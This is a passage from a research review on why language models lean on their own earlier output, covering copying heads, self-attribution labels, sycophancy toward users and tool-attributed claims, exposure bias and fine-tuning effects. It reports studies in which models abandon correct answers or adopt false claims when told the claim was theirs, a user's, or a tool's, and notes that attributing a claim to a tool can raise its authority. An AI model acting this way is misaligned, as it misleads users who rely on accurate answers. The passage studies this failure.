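Researchers disagree about why models repeat themselves. Some attribute it to copying heads, others to repetitive training data. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a version of the first explanation, in which induction heads dominate the output at the expense of other heads. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same data. Starting from random pairs of tokens and always taking the most likely next token, Pythia-160m ended up repeating one token forever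 in 43% of runs and GPT-Neo-125m in 5%. Training data alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. But each prediction used only the last two tokens, and the comparison doesn't refute experiments in which changing the training data changed repetition.

### Each restatement is another target

These findings suggest a way for a model's own text to gain influence without any preference for its author. This is an inference, because none of the experiments above set a wrong statement in a model's output against a right one in its source. Suppose the report gives March *n* times and the summary gives May *m* times. If a copying head gives each March a logit that is δ higher than each May, May's share of the weight on the two dates is

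$$A_{\text{May}} = \frac{m}{m + n\,e^{\delta}}$$

The table shows this share when the report gives the date once.

| Times the summary gives May | Equal logits | March's logit higher by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 75% | 52% |
| 5 | 83% | 65% |

Even a head that favours the report's sentence over any single mention of May gives more total attention to May after three mentions. Wang's attention measurements fit this pattern. In the left-to-right models examined, each copy of a noun received less attention as copies were added, but the copies together received more. The noun's probability eventually fell, however, so more attention does not always come with higher probability.

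The model's phrasing could add to the effect. If the model describes the closure in similar words each time, its earlier sentences will match the newest text more closely than the report's do, making δ negative. A model may also respond to signs that it wrote a passage itself, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on this. The same arithmetic also applies when a user repeats a wrong date, and it favours the source when the report gives March in several places and the summary has mentioned May only once.

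## Whether the model treats text as its own

Attention heads that copy earlier text can repeat a wrong date regardless of who wrote it. But a model might also give a statement more weight because it identifies the statement as its own. It could use three signals to do this. The role marker places text in the assistant's turn. An explicit label, such as "your earlier answer", can attribute any text to the model, even inside a user message. The text may also be familiar because its wording or content is what the model would have produced anyway.

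In the factory example, these signals usually appear together. "The plant closed in May" is in the assistant's turn, the user may call it "your summary", and the model chose both the phrasing and the month. Researchers have tested the explicit label more directly than the role marker or familiarity.

### A Yes or No in the model's own turn

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a one-word answer in the assistant's turn and measured how it changed the model's answer to a different question. In one example, the user asks "Is chess a sport?", the assistant's turn contains Yes or No, and the user then asks whether chess is mainly a hobby. The questions covered 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, and formed 3,600 ordered pairs. In a system prompt, Armstrong told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey.

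The 22 open-weight models had 0.5 to 73 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nineteen were instruction-tuned, and three were base models, which have not had that training.

The two versions of each conversation differ in exactly one token, so any change in the follow-up answer must come from that token. Armstrong calls the change the coupling:

$$\kappa = \ell(\text{follow-up} \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{follow-up} \mid \text{No}), \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{No}}}$$

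Suppose the model answers Yes to the follow-up with 80% probability after an inserted Yes and 60% after an inserted No. The log-odds *ℓ* are 1.39 and 0.41, so the coupling is 0.98. A negative coupling would mean that an inserted Yes made a second Yes less likely.

The inserted word changed the probability of Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the small Qwen3-0.6B. The word often didn't change the answer. On about two-thirds of the pairs, the instruction-tuned models were at least 99% sure of their answer when asked the follow-up question alone, so even a large shift in log-odds could leave the answer the same.

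In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, the coupling was negative on more than half of the pairs, so the effect was also not a simple pull towards repeating the earlier answer. The questions themselves can explain some of the negative couplings, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit may be less inclined to call it a vegetable. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the same pairs gave mostly positive couplings in all three base models.

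### One direction for many topics

To find what the inserted answer changes in the model, Armstrong subtracted the hidden state at the word "No" from the one at the word "Yes" in the same position. This gives a separate vector for each question, called the commitment direction.

If two questions have similar commitment directions, an answer to one tends to push the answer to the other the same way. On subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer, the rank correlation between the similarity of the directions and the coupling between the answers was 0.43 to 0.85, depending on the model. It was 0.27 to 0.68 after correcting for how similar the questions were in wording and in the hidden states before the answer. The correlation was close to zero in most of the untrained networks tested.

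Averaging the commitment directions over many questions gives one shared direction per model. Armstrong removed this direction at every token, in the band of layers where later tokens pick up the inserted answer, by replacing each hidden state's component along it with the average value on ordinary text. This left no more than 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. One direction can therefore account for most of the coupling, whether the topic is chess or politicians.

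The location of the inserted answer's trace also shows that the model relays the answer through the tokens of the follow-up question. Copying the "Yes" state into the "No" conversation at an early layer reproduced nearly all the coupling. Copying it at later layers reproduced less and less, because those tokens had already picked up the answer. This transfer began 35% to 65% of the way through the layers in the Qwen models. In the other model families, it began at 15% to 30% and was more gradual.

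Whether the direction represents authorship is less clear. The experiment compares Yes with No in the model's own turn, not the model's turn with the user's, so a Yes in a user message might leave much the same trace. Calling the direction "commitment" is therefore an interpretation, and it may partly represent a general leaning towards yes or no.

### Size, tuning and the system prompt

Armstrong distinguishes the trace an answer leaves from that trace's effect on the next question. The trace was similar across topics in every model, but its effect varied with the model's training and the prompt. To measure the effect separately, Armstrong added a fixed amount of the shared direction to the conversation with the inserted No. This should make Yes more likely in a model that simply favours consistency.

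The table compares the three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, plus a later tuned release of Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Question pairs with positive coupling | Questions on which the added direction made Yes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
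| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, tuned | 12% | 96% |

Instruction tuning made opposite responses more common in all three families, but that is only three comparisons. The sign depended mostly on the follow-up question. How strongly the question responded to the added direction predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20 models tested, while the strength of the trace left by the earlier answer hardly predicted it.

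Changing only the system prompt could reverse the effect. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling with the survey prompt, compared with 81% with a prompt that called the model a helpful assistant. The inserted answer was in the assistant's turn both times, so the role marker alone doesn't determine how a model uses its earlier words. The survey prompt also gave the model a persona, and it is debatable whether a reply in that persona counts as the model's own view. In five other models, the two prompts produced much more similar results.

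In larger models, the coupling is spread across more attention heads. Armstrong copied the outputs of the ten most important heads from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, this reproduced all of the coupling or more, because other heads had the opposite effect. It reproduced 41% to 79% in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 28% to 40% in the two largest. Some of this decline is expected, because ten heads are a much smaller fraction of a large model.

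### What removal costs

Removing the shared direction at every token damaged some models badly. Gemma-2-27B's perplexity rose to 15 times its normal value, and its accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, fell by 23 points. Most of the damage came from changing the first token, the usual attention sink. When Armstrong left that token alone, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B. At most 14% of the coupling remained.

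The lower-compute version still changed some models' answers when the context contained no earlier answer. Sixteen of the 19 models kept at least 90% of their answers to single questions, but Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78%, Qwen3-4B kept 66% and Qwen3-1.7B kept 60%. In those three models, the shared direction is clearly not specific to earlier answers.

Armstrong did not test tasks in which a model has to stay consistent across turns, where removing the coupling could do harm. The inserted answers were also single words that the models hadn't generated. A sentence about a factory closing contains much more information than "Yes", and it could influence later text in other ways.

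### A label that says "your previous answer"

A label can attribute text to the model without any role marker. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested such labels with 78 moral dilemmas that have no agreed right answer. Eight models rated each dilemma from 1 to 7. In a new prompt, the researchers then told each model that either the model itself, the user or another AI had previously chosen a rating other than the model's favourite.

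They counted the model as committed if it now gave the planted rating a higher probability than its original favourite. The effect was largest in three models:

| Model | Attributed to the model | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Only the attribution changed along each row, so these models gave the same rating more weight when the prompt attributed it to them. That attribution was always false, because the models had preferred a different rating.

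The other five were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-3.7-Max, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Phi-4. They adopted a rating presented as their own previous answer in only 12% to 42% of trials. All five still adopted ratings attributed to themselves more often than ratings attributed to another AI, by 5 to 27 points. Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models, but they count Phi-4 as newer here and group it with the older or smaller models elsewhere in the paper.

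Much of the effect can depend on the word "your". On 20 of the dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted rating 80.6% of the time when the prompt contained both "Note that" and "your", 24.2% with "your" alone, 13.3% with "Note that" alone, and 10.8% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone raised the rate from 10.0% with neutral wording to 35.8%. The wording made little difference to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

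Wang and Koch also tested whether models would keep the planted ratings they had adopted when given a counterargument. Seven of the models kept 26% to 47% of these ratings, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. The attributed source no longer mattered at this stage. GPT-4o kept about 24% of its adopted ratings whether the prompt had attributed them to the model, the user or another AI. The counterargument came in a separate prompt that repeated the planted rating, so the test shows how well the rating withstood an objection rather than how a model defends a reply it gave earlier in the conversation.

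### The same label on factual questions

In a moral dilemma, a model can easily go along with a view it supposedly held earlier, because neither view is demonstrably wrong. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,052 MMLU questions, which have right answers. The researchers first instructed each model to write arguments, one to ten sentences long, for the wrong options. The model then answered each question in a fresh session, and if it was right, they showed it one of the arguments it had written.

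The prompt either left the argument unlabeled or labeled it as the model's own output from a separate earlier session. This label was true, unlike the one on the moral dilemmas. The table shows how often each model gave up its correct answer.

| Model | Unlabeled argument | Labeled as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |
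| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |

The label made every model change its answer more often, by 7.1 points on average. Within the Qwen family, the effect fell from 18.7 points in the smallest model to 15.0 and then 2.9 in the largest. The trend may not be due to size alone, because the 35B model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

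Llama-3.1-8B gave in almost every time without the label, so the label could hardly increase its rate. But Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.1 gave in about equally often without the label, and adding it had a much larger effect on GPT-5.1. How easily an argument sways a model therefore doesn't determine how much it responds to being named as the author.

The experiment had no label naming another model as the author, so some of the increase could come from attributing the argument to anyone, or from the extra attention a note draws to it. Wang and Koch's comparison with another AI makes it more likely that self-attribution itself has an effect, though their task was different.

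The role marker also did not reliably keep models from abandoning their own correct answers. Each answer was the model's actual reply, and the wrong argument came later as a challenge to it. Even when the argument had no label, models abandoned the correct answer nearly half the time on average.

### Familiar text without a label

A model that recognised and trusted its own style should be persuaded more by its own arguments than by other models' arguments, even without a label. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested this with ten-sentence arguments. Models gave up correct answers 50.2% of the time after their own arguments and 48.6% of the time after arguments by the other six models.

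This average combines differences in both directions. Qwen3.5-4B changed its answer 10.2 points less often after other models' arguments than after its own, and GPT-5.1 did so 5.8 points less often, while Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer 4.0 points more often. These differences may not come from style. GPT-5.1 wrote some of the most persuasive arguments, so the other models' arguments it read were usually weaker than its own. The comparison shows no sign of a general preference for familiar style, but it can't rule out a small one.

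Familiar content has a clearer effect. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, sampled answers to arithmetic problems to find the wrong answer each model gave most often. They then gave the model that number as if it came from a user or a tool, and compared its effect with that of wrong numbers the model had never given. Those numbers were about as far from the correct answer and matched its last digit equally often.

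All nine models accepted their own typical error more often than the alternatives. Gemma-4-31B accepted it 65% of the time, against 6% for the alternatives. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted theirs 99% of the time, against 63% to 66%. The prompts attributed these wrong numbers to someone else. The models didn't need to recognise the numbers as their own to accept them, because they already assigned them a high probability.

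If a model wrote "May" because that month seemed plausible, it might accept "May" again for the same reason, even when the word now appears in a user's message. An experiment that compares a model's own text with another author's therefore has to use content that the model finds equally probable, or it may mistake an effect of plausibility for one of authorship.

### The pull of tools and other sources

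Many experiments set a model's own view against a claim from outside. In the same arithmetic tests, Kawada and Kellis measured how much a model's initial leaning still counted after it saw a proposed answer. Let *q* be the probabilities the model gives without the proposal and *p* the probabilities it gives afterwards. For a proposed answer *v* and another answer *y*:

$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

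Here *φ* is the push from the proposal, and *w* is the weight on the model's initial leaning. For an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule, *w* would be 1, and the source's reliability would affect only *φ*.

In all nine models, the weight on the model's initial leaning was lower when the proposed number came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). In Gemma-4-E4B, the weights were 0.00 for tools and 0.60 for users. If this model initially finds the correct answer 55 times as likely as the proposed wrong one, that leaning still counts as odds of about 11 to 1 after a user's proposal. After a tool's proposal, the initial leaning has no effect, and only the effect of the proposal remains.

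The weight varied by less than 0.1 between different wordings from the same type of source, which suggests that the role marker itself has an effect. Wording still affected how often models adopted a wrong number. They did so more often when a user reported what a calculator had shown than when the user said "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 points. A model can't check such a report, so anyone who can write to the context can give a claim more authority by attributing it to a tool.

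The initial leaning in these tests is the answer the model would have given without the proposal, not text it has written. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, come closer to a real conversation, because in some of their tests the model has already answered. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for factual sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's false belief.

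The researchers took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. Models switched to that option far more often when the claim came from an expert, reference work or other apparently credible source than when the user stated it as their own belief, and least often when it came from an unspecified third party. Models also followed a source more often when its stated record of correct answers was better. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option.

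The same patterns appeared when the claim came after the model's correct reply, so a reply in the assistant's turn doesn't reliably protect an answer against a credible claim. The tests don't isolate how much resistance the reply adds. That would require comparing conversations that are identical except for the reply.

Most of these models responded nearly as strongly when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool returned it directly. The apparent quality of the evidence may therefore matter more than the role marker in determining whether a model changes its answer. Kawada and Kellis found a consistent difference between tools and users, but they tested other models on arithmetic and measured the weight on the initial leaning as well as the final answer.

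A model that keeps its own answer may resist suggestions in general. On a mix of questions it had first answered correctly and incorrectly, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's 78% of the time and the source's 98%. Opus 5 resisted both kinds of suggestion, including ones that would have corrected a mistake, so its resistance is poor evidence that it favors its own text in particular.

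### Authorship can matter without extra attention

Most of these experiments test behaviour. They show that changing a label or a source changes the answer, but they do not show that the model attends more to text it identifies as its own. Authorship could instead affect the information that attention passes on from the text.

Suppose an attention head gives "May" a weight of 0.10 in two prompts, but only one prompt introduces the date as "your earlier answer". Because the label comes before "May", the hidden state at "May" may have picked up information about it by the middle layers. The value vector at "May" would then differ between the prompts, and so would the head's output, even though the attention weight is the same. The causal mask prevents a label that comes after the date from changing the hidden state at "May", but the label can still affect the hidden states and queries of later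 tokens.

Armstrong's experiments show that a trace in the hidden states can carry the effect of an earlier answer, but not whether the model gave that answer more attention because of its role marker. In the test that changed the system prompt, the most important heads had the opposite effect on the follow-up answer. This could come from different attention weights, value vectors or both.

Finding a signal of authorship in a model's hidden states would not show that the model uses it. Kawada and Kellis studied a related judgment, whether a proposed answer is valid. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. In a Llama model, the researchers could read a validity signal from the hidden states, but changing it hardly affected the answer. Changing the signal did affect the answer in a Gemma model.

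Shapira and colleagues provide causal evidence about the weights involved in accepting claims. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they selected 1,000 weights that supported agreement with a user's false belief and set them to zero. The models then agreed with users less often, but they also learned less from credible sources, even when those sources corrected a mistake. Performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to normal. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using only claims from credible sources, about a third were also in the first set.

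Users and outside sources seem to influence answers partly through the same weights. These weights were selected without using any claims attributed to the model itself, so whether a claim labeled "your earlier answer" also influences answers through them is untested.

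## How training shapes reliance on earlier output

A model learns how far to rely on earlier text during training. In pretraining, it reads documents that people wrote and learns to give each token *w<sub>t</sub>* a high probability, given the tokens before it. The loss that training minimises is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If a news article says that a factory closed in March, any later mention of the closing month will almost certainly be March too, so copying the earlier month lowers the training loss. Because published documents seldom contradict themselves, training includes few examples in which the model has to overrule an earlier statement.

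This reasoning explains why a model would rely on earlier text in general, but not why it would prefer its own text to the source it was given, since the model wrote none of its pretraining text.

### Exposure bias

Pretraining uses teacher forcing, so the model learns to predict each token from the document's real preceding text, even where it would have predicted something else. When the model is later used, the preceding text includes its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias (*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, 2026).

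Suppose a developer trains a model on factory reports paired with correct summaries. In every example, the summary's first mention of the closure gives the same month as the report. The model can then get the second mention right by copying the month from either the report or the earlier part of the summary, and the loss is the same either way. The two habits lead to different answers only when the model's first mention gives a different month from the report, which never happened in training.

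*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that such errors cascade, so their total grows faster than the length of the output. For example, if each sentence had a 1% chance of containing an error when all earlier sentences were correct, and a 10% chance after the first error, a 100-sentence summary would contain 4.3 errors on average and a 200-sentence summary 12.2. If errors had no effect on later sentences, the averages would be 1 and 2. The severity of exposure bias depends on the second probability, which only experiments can establish.

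### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured how much translation models relied on the source sentence and how much on the prefix, meaning the translation so far. They trained encoder-decoder transformers of the 2017 design to translate English into French.

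They used layerwise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of the most likely next token and works backwards through the network. Each neuron *j* divides its relevance *R<sub>j</sub>* among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their positive contributions *z<sup>+</sup>*. Leaving aside bias terms, neuron *i* receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \, \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}$$

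If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its inputs contributed 2, 1 and −1, they receive 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which is the conservation rule. With the total set to 1, the relevance that reaches the input tokens at step *t* satisfies

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

Unlike attention shares, this measure can trace a prefix token's relevance back to the source words that contributed to it. But the result depends on the rule for dividing relevance. Voita and colleagues ignored negative contributions because including them gave patterns that looked unreasonable. The method also only divides up an existing prediction, so it can't show what the model would have written from a different source.

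In Voita and colleagues' experiments, the source's contribution fell as the translation got longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. These models use separate softmaxes for the source and the prefix, so a longer prefix can't cause the fall by diluting the attention weights on the source. Voita and colleagues suggest that as the prefix grows, the model is less uncertain about which source words to use next but has to do more to keep the sentence fluent.

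In a model trained on one million sentence pairs, the source's contribution fell, then rose, then fell slightly during training. Most of the change came early, as did the faster fading of the prompt that Xiang observed in Pythia-160m. After about 20,000 batches, the model already relied on nearly the same tokens as it did at the end of training. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million pairs, generally relied more on the source.

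### Unrelated prefixes

Voita and colleagues then fed the model three kinds of prefix: a human translation of the source sentence, the model's own translation, and a fluent French translation of a different sentence. The source contributed more after the model's own translation than after the human one, perhaps because the model's translations were simpler. So the model didn't neglect the source when it had written the prefix itself.

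The source's contribution dropped sharply at every position after an unrelated prefix, even when the prefix was a single token. The remaining contribution was spread widely over the source sentence. The model relied much more on the preceding French text than on the English sentence it had to translate, which is how researchers describe hallucination in translation.

To see whether exposure bias was responsible, the researchers compared standard training with minimum risk training. In this method, the model generates candidate translations *ỹ* of a source sentence *x*, and a score Δ measures how far each one is from the reference *y*. Training minimises the expected score:

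$$\sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

In minimum risk training, a model learns from its own translations, including bad ones. Of the models compared, the one trained this way relied most on the source when given an unrelated prefix and was the most selective about which source words it used. It also relied more on the source than the standard model did when both continued their own translations.

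Voita and colleagues conclude that models with exposure bias over-rely on their prefix. Minimum risk training also differs from standard training by optimising whole sentences, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the cause. A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. Replacing 10% of the words in the training translations with random words made the model rely more on the source. Doing the same to the source sentences made it rely less on the source when it was given an unrelated prefix. A model seems to rely less on whichever text was less dependable in training.

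### How far models recover

A year earlier, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*) had questioned whether errors build up at all. The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue an article after either a real passage or one it had generated itself. If exposure bias were serious, the model should produce much better text after the real passage.

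The difference was small:

| Measure | Advantage of a real passage |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores for quality and diversity | under 1% |
| Error in next-word probabilities | up to about 3% |
| Human ratings of quality | about 1% |
| Human ratings of consistency with the passage | 3% to 4% |

None of these gaps clearly grew as the passages lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens, and automatic tests with 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. Shuffling the words of a real passage did more damage, lowering one automatic score by 6% to 10%. But the loss shrank as the model kept writing, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery. They also argue that the text a model is most likely to write resembles text that was common in training, so the model should handle it well.

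These results are weak evidence about factual errors because the model had no source and none of the measures covered factual accuracy. In one example, the model fluently continues an air marshal's biography with a claim that he flew Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. A summary that keeps repeating "May" would also score well for fluency and consistency.

The two studies are consistent, because a language model can return to fluent prose after a bad passage and a translation model can write fluent French that has little to do with its source.

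In the more recent *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), a small Qwen3 model learned from reasoning that larger models had written. The paper reports that this training left the small model increasingly vulnerable to its own deviations in style, so errors accumulated quickly as it generated text. Because other models wrote the training text, the small model's own writing differed from it more than the writing of He and colleagues' model differed from Wikipedia. This larger mismatch may explain part of the disagreement.

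### Loss on the assistant's turns only

After pretraining, developers fine-tune models on conversations, usually with a loss that counts only the assistant's tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced the Tülu models, describes the standard method, which sets the loss to zero on user messages and trains the model to predict each reply from the whole conversation before it, including any earlier replies, which also come from the dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: predicting the user's words wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

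A model still learns to use its source when the mask is applied, because user tokens affect the predicted reply through attention and training adjusts how the model reads them. It doesn't learn to write user text at this stage. This plausibly makes the assistant's turns a special category for the model, but testing that would require training the same model on the same conversations with and without the mask.

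The content of the conversations may matter more. If the earlier replies in a dataset are mostly good, the model rarely sees the assistant correct an earlier statement. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted correction markers such as "Wait" and "However" in fine-tuning datasets. The median example had none in four common datasets of ordinary replies, compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets of text from reasoning models.

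Tsui also placed the same error either in the user's message or in the assistant's turn, and let 14 open-weight models without reasoning training continue. The blind spot is the proportional loss of accuracy when the error is in the assistant's turn:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 21% of the time after its own, its accuracy is 65% lower after its own error, and this relative drop is called its blind spot. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%, so the training data can change this behaviour, but that doesn't prove that a lack of corrections in the training data caused it.

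The comparison changes both who appears to have made the error and when the model can correct it. After a user's error, the model starts a new reply, but after an error in its own turn, it has to change course partway through. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences. The overall effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when the user appeared to have made them, though they may not have known enough to catch the rest.

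### Role markers and attention

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, looked in the attention weights for a learned difference between the user and assistant roles. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked for it, and supplied the opening of the answer. They ran each fine-tuned model on this input once with its chat template, which assigned the text to the user and the opening to the assistant, and once without the template.

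With the chat template, attention shifted from the user's tokens to the assistant's in every model examined, and most models found the hidden sentence less often. The words were the same with and without the template, so the role markers must have caused the shift. This is unusually direct evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to attend more to text in its own turn.

However, the measurement covered only one head in a middle layer. Wang and colleagues chose the head that attended most to the user's text without the template, so it would likely score lower in any other condition. The shift also appeared in models that still found the sentence every time, so it needn't cause errors. When the researchers forced Llama-2-13B-Chat to attend more to the user's text, it recalled 93.8% of the sentence's keywords, up from 92.1% but still below the 95.8% it recalled without the template.

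Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn the bias from examples they can answer without reading the user's text. Other researchers have tested that idea by changing the training data.

### Instruction tuning and the supplied context

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, followed three models with about 7 billion parameters through instruction tuning. At intervals, they gave each model a text that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining, then checked whether its answer followed the text. Llama2-7B's answers followed the text about 30% of the time at the start, 60% at the peak and 35% later in training. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept rising long after that peak.

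The decline continued when the researchers removed training examples about the facts they were testing, and when they kept only examples that came with a context. But it nearly disappeared when they removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context.

Goyal and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer transformer. Examples that require the context have a high loss at first, so they dominate training and push the model towards using the context. Once the model has learned to do this, most of the remaining loss comes from examples that it can also answer from memory, and these push it back towards relying on memory.

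Teacher forcing can make a context redundant in another way. A training example might ask for the top five scorers from a country named in the context. Once the first player's name is in the answer, the model can infer the country from that name without the context, so the example rewards the model for relying on earlier output. Goyal and colleagues count these examples among those that reduce reliance on the context, but their experiments don't measure this effect separately.

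The decline is also measured from a peak, and Llama2-7B ended slightly above where it started. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their released instruction-tuned versions. The researchers gave the models false claims, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, either in one sentence or in a short coherent passage. The table shows how often each model followed the claim.

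| Model | One sentence, base / tuned | Passage, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% / 26.3% | 98.3% / 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% / 22.0% | 100% / 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% / 36.9% | 99.7% / 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much less likely to accept a bare assertion but changed little when the claim came with supporting detail. The attention heads that mattered most were largely the same before and after tuning, so tuning seems to adjust how strongly existing heads act. A 2,000-token report is more like a claim with supporting detail than a bare assertion, which makes it less likely that tuned models generally neglect the source.

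Both studies test whether a model relies on a supplied text or on what it learned in training. Neither tests reliance on the model's own earlier output, so the results are more relevant to why a model first writes "May" in a summary than to why it later repeats the word.

Training a model to rely more on its context can make it worse at other tasks. When Goyal and colleagues added examples with altered facts to a tuning dataset, Llama2-7B followed altered biographies more often, but its accuracy on ordinary reading comprehension fell from 76% to 62%. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a context made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%.

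### Training on the model's own samples

In reinforcement learning, a model generates whole answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The model therefore continues from its own text during training, which largely removes the mismatch behind exposure bias. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) gives this as a reason to skip supervised tuning on the task and start with reinforcement learning when training models to answer from retrieved documents. This is a rationale for the design; the best direct evidence that such training changes the balance between a model's own text and its sources is still the minimum risk result in translation.

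Whether a model learns not to rely on its own earlier mistakes should depend on the reward. If a grader checks only the overall quality of a summary, repeating a wrong month may not lower the score any further. The model also has to correct itself in some samples before training can reinforce that behavior.

Alternatively, a stronger teacher model can supervise the text that a student model writes. *Backtracking When It Strays* reports a problem with this method, which it calls reversed exposure bias. When continuing its own flawed reasoning, the student gave its next token a higher probability than the teacher did. Some of that gap is unavoidable on any text, because the student chose those tokens and would tend to rate them highly.

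Reasoning models usually get a lot of reinforcement learning, but they can still neglect what they are given. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jang and colleagues in which reasoning models followed familiar patterns instead of explicit instructions.

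## Long summaries, image descriptions and reasoning traces

If models rely more on their own text as a long output grows, their attention should shift away from the source and errors should become more common towards the end. Researchers have found both trends in some models, but few of their experiments test whether the shift in attention causes the increase in errors.

### The last fifth of a summary

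In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The models wrote short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the article's length.

To score a summary, a language model first broke each sentence into single claims. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, then compared each claim with every part of the article, and the best match gave the claim a score from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues divided each summary into five equal parts, averaged the scores in each part, and calculated how far the last part fell below the rest:

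$$\text{drop} = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + F_3 + F_4}{4} - F_5$$

Here *F* is the average score of a part. Yang and colleagues call the result sensitivity. Their written definition, taken literally, reverses the subtraction, but their tables follow this formula. The next table gives the scores for long summaries, averaged over the eight article lengths.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Drop in points |
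|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.25 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 4.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 4.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | −0.5 |

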